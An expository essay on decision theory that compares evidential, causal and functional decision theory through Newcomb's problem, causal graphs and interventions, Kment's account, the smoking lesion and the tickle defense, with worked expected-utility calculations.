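# Causal and logical structure in decision-making, and the case against evidential decision theory

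## Three rules for choosing, and the problem that divides them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. In most decision theories, the agent imagines taking each available act, estimates how well things would go, and takes the act with the best estimate. Rival theories differ on which facts should change when the agent imagines acting differently and which should stay the same.

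Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act that would cause the best outcome in expectation. Under functional decision theory (FDT), by far the newest of the three, the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would go with the best outcome, taking into account everything that runs or predicts that procedure. A decision procedure is a function that takes an agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Several people or machines can compute the same one.

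The three rules nearly always pick the same act in everyday choices, but they don't all agree on a puzzle about two boxes that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Most of the examples below express it in dollars, which assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the one before. Probability here is the agent's degree of confidence that something is true, from 0 to 1. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the agent's confidence in A supposing that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), so it is defined only if P(B) is above zero. If it rains on three days in ten, and the bus is late on two of those three, then P(late | rain)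 is 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. Conditioning on B means revising one's probabilities as if one had learned B.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing −8. If she goes out instead, passing has utility 5 and failing −2. She notices that going out is better whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that studying is pointless. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether she studies. Suppose she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent if she does not. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and going out has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6,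 so she should study.

The general formula, for an act a and its possible outcomes o, is

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if a) × U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P(o if a) is the probability that it would come about if the agent took the act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that introduced FDT, point out that all three theories accept this formula. An evidential agent, a causal agent and a functional agent can want exactly the same things and hold the same beliefs about the world. They differ in what they put in for the "if".

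### Three readings of "if"

Probability theory has a ready-made candidate, the conditional probability. With x for whatever the agent has observed so far, EDT is the rule to choose the act a that maximizes

the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | x, a) × U(o)

In evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, an agent evaluates an act by conditioning on it. She works out how pleased she would be if she had just heard that she was going to perform it. Part of the theory's appeal is that it relies on conditional probability, which can be defined in one line, and not on causation. Philosophers have never agreed on what a cause is, and Schwarz recalls that Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word from philosophy altogether. But an agent can't condition on an act that has probability zero, so EDT leaves such acts out of the comparison. An agent who is already certain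 of what she will do will therefore do it, however bad it is.

The problem is that one event can be evidence for another without affecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next will land heads too, but the first toss has no effect on the second. Yudkowsky and Soares use a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learned that a sensible person took the $1, we would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were simply to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would end up with $99 less. "Given that she did" and "if she were to" are different suppositions, and someone deciding what to do seems to need the second.

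Robert Stalnaker, who had just come across Newcomb's problem, proposed what became CDT in a letter of May 1972, later printed as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He suggested keeping the formula for expected utility but replacing the conditional probability of an outcome with the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that would happen". An act can be a sign of a desirable state without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich", he wrote, would count that as a reason to perform the act. Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted in 1981), developed the idea and separated two quantities that earlier writers had not distinguished: how welcome the news of an act would be, and how well the act would serve the agent's goals. In their view, only the second is genuine expected utility.

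David Lewis took the same side in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988), accusing EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant choosing an act for the good news it would give about matters the agent cannot control. Lewis and Brian Skyrms each found a way to state the causal rule without the troublesome conditionals. The agent lists the ways the world might be in the respects she cannot influence. She gives each its present probability, without revising it in light of the act she is considering, and asks how well the act would turn out in each. So when a causal agent imagines acting differently, she changes only the act and its effects.

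Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed FDT decades later. A functional agent also imagines some facts changed and holds others fixed, but she starts by supposing that her decision procedure returns a different output. Her own act and its effects then change. So does the act of anyone else running the same procedure, and so does any accurate prediction of the procedure's output, even one made yesterday. A fact that is merely correlated with her act stays the same.

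### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Before she reached the boxes, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted she would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted she would take both. Its forecasts are right 99 percent of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The agent knows all this, but not which forecast the predictor made.

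| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see into the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. If she could deliberate only before then, her deliberation might influence the prediction, and the causal case for two-boxing would be weaker. She plays only once, so she cannot be building a reputation for later rounds.

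An evidential agent conditions on each act in turn. If she takes one box, the predictor has very probably foreseen it, so box B is 99 percent likely to be full, compared with 1 percent if she takes both.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their account of the evidential agent. That is a slip: their own probabilities give $990,000.)

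A causal agent reasons that nothing she does now can alter what is in box B. Let p be her probability that it is full. Since neither act would change p, the two calculations are

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is $1,000 better for every value of p, so she doesn't need to know p. This is an instance of dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that does better whatever state the world is in.

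The causal agent knows that people like her leave with very little, and she is not trying to outwit the predictor. If she follows her own reasoning, she can see that the predictor will have followed it too, so her p will be close to 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes, and thinks that taking one would get her only $10,000 in expectation, because the box would be just as likely to be empty. In his letter, Stalnaker accepted that it is rational, after taking both boxes, to bet that the million is missing. He wrote that this is no reason for regret, since a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts.

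A functional agent calculates the same expected values as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, and also takes one box, but for a different reason. The predictor forecasts what her decision procedure will return, so when she supposes that the procedure returns "both boxes", she also supposes that the predictor foresaw it. Newcomb's problem therefore separates CDT from EDT and FDT, but an argument for FDT over EDT has to come from other kinds of cases.

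The causal verdict also depends on how the predictor works. Neal thinks two-boxing is right in any version that could be carried out today, but argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. On some views of the mind, that simulation would be conscious, and the chooser could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, and Neal concludes that CDT favors one-boxing in that case. The usual statement of the problem excludes this possibility because the agent is sure that the prediction has already been made.

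### How good the predictor has to be

A 99 percent predictor is far better than the conflict requires. Let R be the predictor's reliability. The evidential value of one-boxing is R × $1,000,000. The value of two-boxing is (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

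2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005

When R is exactly 0.5005, each option is worth $500,500. An evidential agent will therefore give up the $1,000 in box A even if the predictor is only very slightly better than chance, because box B may hold so much more. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two amounts. If box B could hold only ten times as much as box A, the threshold would rise to 0.55, which is still not demanding. A causal agent has no threshold, since R does not enter her comparison.

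Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, even though EDT would then value one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and notes that later philosophers have often been content with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time.

In 1973, Nozick read the letters that readers had sent to Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* about the problem. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and the rest recommended cheating or rejected the problem's assumptions (Gardner, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, 1974). Many of the one-boxers had worked out the .5005 cutoff for themselves and said they would act on it. Because the sample included only people who chose to write in, the proportions are weak evidence of what anyone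 else would choose. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

The threshold applies only if R is the agent's own probability that the predictor is right, given her act and everything else she knows. A good track record with other people does not guarantee that this probability is high. Neal takes an example from a paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which a game-show predictor with a 99 percent record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates all think that one-boxing is silly. Neal observes that she can now work out that box B is almost certainly empty before she has made up her mind. Taking one box would then be evidence that she is an unusual philosophy student whom the predictor got wrong, not that the box holds a million dollars, so an evidential agent would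 take both boxes. EDT and CDT conflict only if the agent's act tells her something about box B that she could not have learned by examining herself first.

### When the rules agree

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three calculations must agree if everything correlated with the act, except the decision procedure that produces it, is correlated with it because the act causes it. Under this condition, conditioning on an act gives no information beyond the act's own effects, and a functional agent has no further dependence to take into account. Lewis criticized the noncausal theory but agreed that it works perfectly well when the causal relations are right for it, and he thought they very often are.

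The condition is sufficient for the rules to pick the same act, but not necessary. If the predictor's reliability is 0.5002, the contents of box B are still correlated with a choice that does not cause them, yet all three kinds of agent take both boxes.

The student with the exam meets the condition if studying helps her to pass and indicates nothing else about her. She no longer meets it if studying also indicates that she is diligent. Suppose that half of all students are diligent. A diligent student passes with probability 0.9 if she studies tonight and 0.8 if she goes out; for the others, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Nearly everyone who studies tonight is diligent, nearly everyone who goes out is not, and this student doesn't know which kind she is. Her conditional probabilities of passing are still about 0.9 and 0.2, so an evidential agent still studies, since studying has an expected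 utility of 0.1 and going out has −0.6. But studying tonight raises any student's probability of passing by only 0.1. Averaged over the two kinds of student, she would pass with probability 0.6 if she studied and 0.5 if she went out. With the same utilities as before, studying is worth −2.6 and going out 1.5, so a causal agent goes out. A functional agent does too, because her past habits are neither an instance of the procedure that makes tonight's decision nor a prediction of its output.

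Nozick used a starker case in his reply to Gardner's readers. A man knows that his father was one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also produces a bent for scholarship. He would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing academia would show that he probably has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it.

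It seems that the man should ignore the correlation between the career and the gene. Many people feel sure that an agent should act on the correlation between a choice of boxes and an accurate prediction of that choice. But in both cases, the fact correlated with the choice was settled beforehand, and the choice does not cause it. EDT keeps both correlations, CDT discards both, and FDT keeps only the one with the prediction. To judge between these theories, we need to know which correlations an agent should keep when it imagines acting differently, and why.

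## What lies downstream of an action

Under CDT, an agent imagines changing only her act and its effects. Lewis tried to say what that involves by asking which possible world, among those where she acts differently, is most similar to ours. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reports the complaint that Lewis's criteria for similarity are too unclear to give definite answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed a more exact method, which uses causal graphs.

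### A graph with a common cause

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Y is downstream of X if a chain of arrows leads from X to Y. Everything else counts as upstream of X, including future events that X does not influence.

An essay on causal models and choice, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, has a simple example. People who take a certain substance get a certain disease less often than people who don't. Perhaps this is because they care more about their health and therefore exercise more, and the exercise protects them. Caring about one's health would then be a common cause of taking the substance and of staying well. Suppose that the substance is a dietary supplement which also helps a little, and that the figures (invented here) are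 these:

| | Share of population | Take the supplement | Get the disease if they take it | Get the disease if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 50% | 80% | 10% | 12% |
| Careless people | 50% | 20% | 40% | 42% |

The graph has three arrows, which run from carefulness to the supplement, from carefulness to the disease, and from the supplement to the disease.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) turns graphs of this kind into sets of equations. Each variable's equation gives its value in terms of the variables with arrows pointing to it and an "error term", which stands for every influence the model leaves out. Taking the supplement depends on carefulness and an error term, while getting the disease depends on carefulness, the supplement and another error term. Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, these run in only one direction. Careful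 people tend to take the supplement, but making someone take it would not make her careful.

### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose we learn that a woman takes the supplement. Four out of five people who take it are careful, so our probability that she is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Our probability that she will get the disease is then

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16

If we had learned that she doesn't take it, the probability that she is careful would have fallen to 0.2, and the probability of disease would have been

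0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.36

The 20-point gap comes from conditioning and overstates the benefit of the supplement, which lowers the risk by only 2 points in either group.

Pearl's do-operator is for working out what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. To calculate the effect of do(take the supplement), we delete the equation that normally determines whether the woman takes it, which amounts to erasing the arrow from carefulness to the supplement. We then write "takes it" wherever the supplement appears in the other equations. Finally, we recalculate everything downstream and leave the rest alone. The probability that she is careful stays at 0.5, so the probability of disease is

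0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25 if she takes the supplement

0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.27 if she does not

A clinical trial that assigned the supplement by coin toss would find the same 2-point gap. The coin toss determines who takes it, so taking it no longer indicates anything about a person's habits.

A common cause can also hide a real effect. Stern imagines that smoking causes lung cancer, but that a gene which makes people smoke also protects them against the cancer. If the two influences balanced exactly, smokers would get cancer no more often than anyone else. The probability of cancer conditional on smoking would then equal the probability conditional on abstaining, even though each smoker would be raising her own risk by smoking.

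### The causal formula

In Pearl's notation, CDT is the rule to choose the act a that maximizes

the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

where x is again whatever the agent has observed. The only change from the evidential formula is that do(a) has replaced a. But a causal agent needs more information to apply the rule. As Yudkowsky and Soares set the theories out, an evidential agent needs only a probability distribution, while a causal agent needs a distribution and a graph.

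Suppose the disease costs $1,000 and the supplement costs $50, and a woman deciding whether to buy the supplement cannot tell whether she is careful or careless. An evidential agent expects to lose $210 if she takes it ($160 from the risk of disease, plus the price) and $360 if she doesn't, so she buys it. A causal agent expects to lose $300 if she takes it and $270 if she doesn't. She doesn't buy it, since it would save her only $20 in expected medical costs.

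Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in a way that makes the disagreement easier to see. They follow Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, who credits the causal version to Skyrms. A full description of the world has an upstream part, K, and a downstream part, C. In the example, K is whether the woman is careful and C is whether she gets the disease. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of K and C together, given an act A, equals P(K | A) × P(C | K and A). The evidential value of A is therefore

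the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × [the sum, over all C, of P(C | K and A) × U(K, C, A)]

and the causal value is

the sum, over all K, of P(K) × [the sum, over all C, of P(C | K and A) × U(K, C, A)]

The expression in square brackets is the same in both. It measures how well the act would turn out if the upstream facts were K. The only difference is that EDT weights this value by the probability of K given the act, while CDT weights it by the unconditional probability of K.

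| | If she is careful | If she is careless | Evidential average | Causal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the supplement | −$150 | −$450 | −$210 | −$300 |
| Don't take it | −$120 | −$420 | −$360 | −$270 |

For the evidential averages, the weights on the two middle columns are 0.8 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.8 in the bottom row. For the causal averages, they are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows. (FDT has a formula of the same form as CDT's, Isaacs and Levinstein note, but a different line between upstream and downstream.)

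In the choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, K is whether the stranger who buys $1 bills for $1,000 is nearby. Suppose that he is nearby one time in a thousand, and that nine out of ten people who take the $1 bill do so because they have seen him. If we heard that someone had taken the $1 bill, we would expect her to end up with about $900. But if someone who knew nothing about the stranger took it, she could expect only about $2, rather than the $100 she would get by taking the other bill.

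Even so, an evidential agent need not take the $1. She conditions on everything she knows, including that she has seen no stranger, so taking the $1 is no longer a sign that one is there. The woman deciding about the supplement can't remove the correlation this way, because she can't tell which kind of person she is.

### Why ignore evidence about upstream facts?

The case for the causal weights has three steps:

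1. An agent wants the outcome that its choice would bring about.
2. Upstream facts do not vary with the choice.
3. So evidence about upstream facts should not count for or against an act.

The supplement example shows why this reasoning is attractive. The woman is either careful or careless, and buying the supplement won't change which she is. Either way, she would be $30 better off without it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If someone told her which kind of person she was, she would decide against the supplement whatever the answer. She can work this out now, and it would be odd to go against what she knows she would choose if she were better informed.

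An evidentialist can agree that buying the supplement would not make the woman careful, but still deny that upstream facts are constant in the sense that matters for the choice. As Isaacs and Levinstein put the reply, an agent who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act should consider only worlds in which she performs it. Weighted by probability, the woman is careful in 80 percent of the worlds where she takes the supplement. The causal agent's figure of 50 percent includes worlds where she doesn't take it, and if she takes it, she is not in one of those. On this view, evidence about upstream facts counts, because it bears on which world the agent will turn out to be in. Jeffrey thought there was no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, "for you make the news".

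The evidentialist also has an answer to the argument from the better-informed self. If the woman knew that she was careful, taking the supplement would give her no more evidence of it, and she shouldn't take it according to EDT either. But she doesn't know, and the evidentialist sees no reason for her to choose as if she did.

The two sides make different comparisons. A causal agent takes each way the world might be and compares the acts within it. An evidential agent compares the worlds she would expect to be in after each act. The words "bring about" in step 1 already favor the causal comparison, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who simply wants to end up in a good world. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they concede that it is "far from clear" that its policy is irrational when described this way. They rest their case on particular choices in which EDT gives bad advice.

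Gallow objects to step 3 from the causal side. He agrees that an agent should ignore news about how good the world already is, but thinks she should not ignore news about how much good her act would do. In one of his cases, Death has predicted whether a traveler will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting there. The chance that he is in the city she goes to is 90 percent if she goes to Damascus and 60 percent if she goes to Aleppo. A causal agent uses her present probability for Death's whereabouts, which depends on where she thinks she will go. She favors Aleppo while her probability of going there is below 80 percent, and Damascus once it is higher. So once she decides on Aleppo, Damascus is the better choice according to CDT. The supplement case doesn't have this problem. If the woman became sure that she was going to buy the supplement, her probability of being careful would rise to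 0.8, but not buying it would still be $30 better.

### When the agent doesn't know the graph

So far, the agent has known the direction of the causal arrows, but in practice she may not. Suppose the only available survey recorded who took the supplement and who got the disease, and the disease rate was 16 percent among those who took it and 36 percent among those who didn't. A graph with a single arrow, from the supplement to the disease, would fit these figures as well as the graph with the common cause. On the single-arrow graph, conditioning and intervening give the same result, and the supplement is worth $200 in avoided medical costs.

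Stern proposes that a causal agent in this position should average over the causal hypotheses she takes seriously, each of which consists of a graph and a set of chances that fits it. For each hypothesis, the agent works out how well the act would go if she intervened to perform it. She then weights the results by her present confidence in the hypotheses. Lewis's version of CDT has the same structure, but his hypotheses describe everything the agent cares about in full detail, and James Joyce objected that nobody can hold a hypothesis that detailed in mind. A graph with a handful of variables is easier to manage. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) also derives probabilities over causal structures from axioms of rational choice. One axiom is that choosing an act amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model.

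For the supplement, let q be the woman's probability that the single-arrow graph is right. If it is, buying the supplement gains her $150 after the price. If the common-cause graph is right, buying it loses her $30. She should buy it when

150 × q − 30 × (1 − q) > 0

q > 1/6

A causal agent can therefore buy the supplement even if she thinks the correlation is probably spurious. She would buy it because it might work well, not because of what buying it would indicate about her.

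When she does this calculation, she must not revise q in light of the act she is considering. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* shows why with an example that develops a point of Stern's. An agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, there is a 90 percent chance that she will intervene to perform an act and a 90 percent chance of a certain outcome. On the other, both chances are 10 percent. Each hypothesis treats the intervention and the outcome as independent. But intervening would be evidence for the hypothesis with the higher chances, and would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. If she conditioned on the intervention, her probability of the outcome would go from 0.5 to

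0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

She would then be acting on a spurious correlation even though she had treated her act as an intervention. If she keeps both weights at 0.5, the probability of the outcome stays at 0.5 whatever she does.

This result counts against an attractive way of reconciling EDT and CDT. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate is misplaced, because the two sides disagree only about whether to condition on an event or on an intervention that brings it about. Hitchcock extended their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016). But conditioning on an intervention can still go wrong if the agent is unsure about the causal facts.

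The essay also gives reasons to doubt that choices are interventions in Pearl's sense. An intervention has to be independent of the act's other causes. A robot's program and circumstances may fully determine what it does, leaving no room for an independent cause, yet the robot still has decisions to make. Random twitches in a person's muscles might be independent in the right way, but she doesn't control them. According to the essay, CDT can do without interventions. An agent who lists the upstream possibilities in enough detail, including whether she is careful, can condition on the ordinary act within each of them. In the table of results for the supplement, this method gave the same totals as the do-operator.

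### Kment's account

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causes matter. They usually say that an agent should choose the act with the best effects. In his example, you and Mary each have a button, and if either of you presses your button today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening whatever you do. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement. But you care only that the world improves, not who causes it, so pressing is no better than not pressing.

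Instead of telling the agent to choose the act with the best effects, Kment proposes that she hold fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect and ask what would follow from each act, given those facts. They include the past, the laws of nature, and Mary's press, even though her press is still in the future. This proposal resembles ordinary CDT but gives a different answer in a case that Kment takes from Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. You have to decide whether to raise your arm, and your payoff depends on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, made it inevitable that you would not raise it.

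| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. P is the proposition that they rule out your raising your arm. You can't influence the past or the laws, so P is upstream of your choice. Raising your arm is $9 better whether P is true or false, so standard CDT recommends it. But if you raise it, P must be false and you will lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P must be true and you will win $1. You could win the $10 prize only by raising your arm when the past and the laws ruled that out. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep your arm down.

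Kment excludes such worlds by having the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts she can't affect. He proves that she should then follow EDT if she is certain that those facts determine what she will do, and CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, the value of an act is a weighted average of its evidential and causal values. The weight on the evidential value is her probability that those facts determine what she does, given that they leave this act possible.

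In Newcomb's problem, the advice can change abruptly. An agent might be 99 percent sure that the prediction is right and think box B is as likely to be full as empty. If she is certain that the facts she can't affect determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that they make one of the acts 99.99 percent likely but don't determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Critics find it implausible that such a small difference in belief should matter so much. Kment replies that we should expect the jump if an agent ought to assess each act on the assumption that it is possible. If she thinks the facts determine her choice, one-boxing is possible only if they determine that she one-boxes, and then box B is very probably full. If she thinks they leave both acts open, she learns nothing about the box by assuming that one-boxing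 is possible.

The reply explains where the jump comes from, but someone who finds the jump implausible could just as well take it as a reason to reject the assumption. The account also favors one-boxing more often than the even division between EDT and CDT might suggest. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not the facts determine her choice. With the values above, Kment's formula favors one-boxing once she thinks the probability that the facts determine her choice is more than about 0.2 percent.

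His result also does not require a predictor. It implies that a woman who is certain that the past and the laws have settled whether she will take the supplement should follow EDT, and so should pay $50 for something that saves her $20. Anyone who thinks she should not buy it, whether or not determinism is true, needs a different solution to Ahmed's bet.

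## The smoking lesion and the cosmic ray problem

Someone who judges decision theories by their payoffs can't use Newcomb's problem as an argument against EDT, since evidential agents usually leave with a million dollars. The essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argues that most of the original reasons for preferring CDT to EDT fail by this standard. In 1980, Brian Skyrms described the best-known case in which an evidential agent seems to lose.

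An agent is deciding whether to smoke in a world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99 percent of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1 percent of people without the lesion get this cancer. The agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

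Gibbard and Harper noticed that this is Newcomb's problem with the names changed:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Take box B only | Refrain |
| Disposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Disposition to take one box | No lesion |
| Forecast of two-boxing, so box B is empty | Cancer, so the agent dies |
| Forecast of one-boxing, so box B is full | No cancer, so the agent lives |

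Yudkowsky and Soares's model treats everyone who smokes as having the lesion and everyone who refrains as lacking it. An evidential agent therefore calculates the same figures as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains. But smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining whether she has the lesion ($11,000 against $10,000) or not ($991,000 against $990,000). By refraining, she loses $1,000 without lowering her risk of cancer.

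The correlation does not have to be this strong. Let s be the probability that a smoker has the lesion and r the probability that an abstainer does. The difference in their cancer rates is 0.98 × (s − r), so an evidential agent refrains when

0.98 × (s − r) × 1,000,000 > 1,000

s − r > 0.00102

If smokers are even about a tenth of a percentage point more likely to have the lesion, she will give up smoking.

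A causal agent smokes, because her act doesn't affect her chance of cancer. So does a functional agent, since a tumor neither runs her decision procedure nor predicts its output. To show this, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify that the lesion changes what people want, so an agent with the lesion runs a procedure with different aims from an agent without it. They give the functional agent two possible sets of aims, under which smoking is worth either $1,000 or −$1 to her, and suppose that she can't tell which set she has. If p is her probability of having the lesion, the procedure with the pro-smoking aims has probability p of controlling what she does, so she calculates that smoking is better by p × $1,000.

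### Binding oneself in advance

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke. In both cases, something her act does not affect has settled whether she gets the million, and she only has to decide whether to take a sure $1,000. Causal decision theorists use the parallel to argue for two-boxing. They say that refraining from smoking is plainly irrational, so one-boxing must be too.

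Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2010. Suppose someone offers a causal agent two contracts. One binds her to take only box B, and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. The other binds her not to smoke, and takes effect before the cancer spreads. By her own causal reasoning, signing the Newcomb contract would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. She would refuse the smoking contract even if it were free, because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking, which she values at $1,000, and leave her risk of cancer unchanged.

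The difference between the two problems therefore matters even to a causal agent, because changing her plans early enough would change the forecast but not the lesion. The correlation between smoking and cancer is spurious in the sense that it would not persist if she chose differently.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common position that it is rational to make yourself disposed to one-box beforehand, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Signing the contract would cause a favorable forecast, but choosing one box after the forecast would not. So the test defeats the argument that one-boxing must be irrational because refraining from smoking is, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do if she reaches the boxes without having signed the contract.

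### The tickle defense

An evidentialist can point out that the calculation leaves out whether the agent feels like smoking, which she would normally know. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential reasoning and CDT both give the correct answer in such cases.

His argument is called the "tickle defense". Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a story about a man whose little finger tickles exactly when the predictor has filled box B. Once he has noticed whether his finger tickles, he can learn nothing more about the box from his own choice. Most agents have no such tickle, but Eells thought they have something equally useful, a "metatickle", which is a full description of their own beliefs and desires.

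Let C be the proposition that the agent has the lesion, A that she smokes, and T the description of her beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the argument as follows:

1. The lesion can affect what she does only through her beliefs and desires. So for someone with the beliefs and desires in T, smoking is equally probable with or without the lesion: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so her probability for T is 1. For her, then, P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
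3. If smoking is independent of the lesion, the lesion is independent of smoking: P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. Smoking is correlated with cancer only because of the lesion. So her probability of cancer is the same whether she smokes or not.

Suppose, for example, that half of all people crave cigarettes, and that the lesion is present in 95 percent of people with the craving and 5 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that 90 percent of people with the craving smoke and 10 percent of people without it do, regardless of whether they have the lesion. Overall, 86 percent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 14 percent of abstainers. Among people with the craving, however, the figure is 95 percent for smokers and abstainers alike. When an evidential agent notices that she craves a cigarette, her probability of cancer rises to 94.1 percent, and refraining wouldn't lower it. She values smoking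 at $60,000 and refraining at $59,000, so she smokes.

Eells gave the same argument about Newcomb's problem, where the common cause of the choice and the forecast is whatever the predictor detected in the agent. If this consists of beliefs and desires that she already knows about, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B, and she takes both boxes. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT, but it is a problem for anyone drawn to EDT because agents who follow it win the million.

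Eells's argument may not apply to the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can't learn about box B by examining herself. Neal takes this condition to mean that she also can't learn about the box from any inclination she notices partway through deliberating, so on his definition Eells has described a different problem.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumptions about self-knowledge. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, summarizes the defense as holding that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that she knows this. Lewis objected that people who don't know their own minds also need advice, and that EDT may give them the wrong advice. Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent might know all her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choices. If she doubted that she maximizes expected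 utility, for instance, she could still learn something about the lesion from her choice. Eells considered a lesion that works by changing the agent's decision rule. He answered that she will believe this influence is negligible compared with that of her upbringing and the other sources of her rationality. His answer is plausible for an arterial lesion, but much less so for a predictor who has studied how she reasons.

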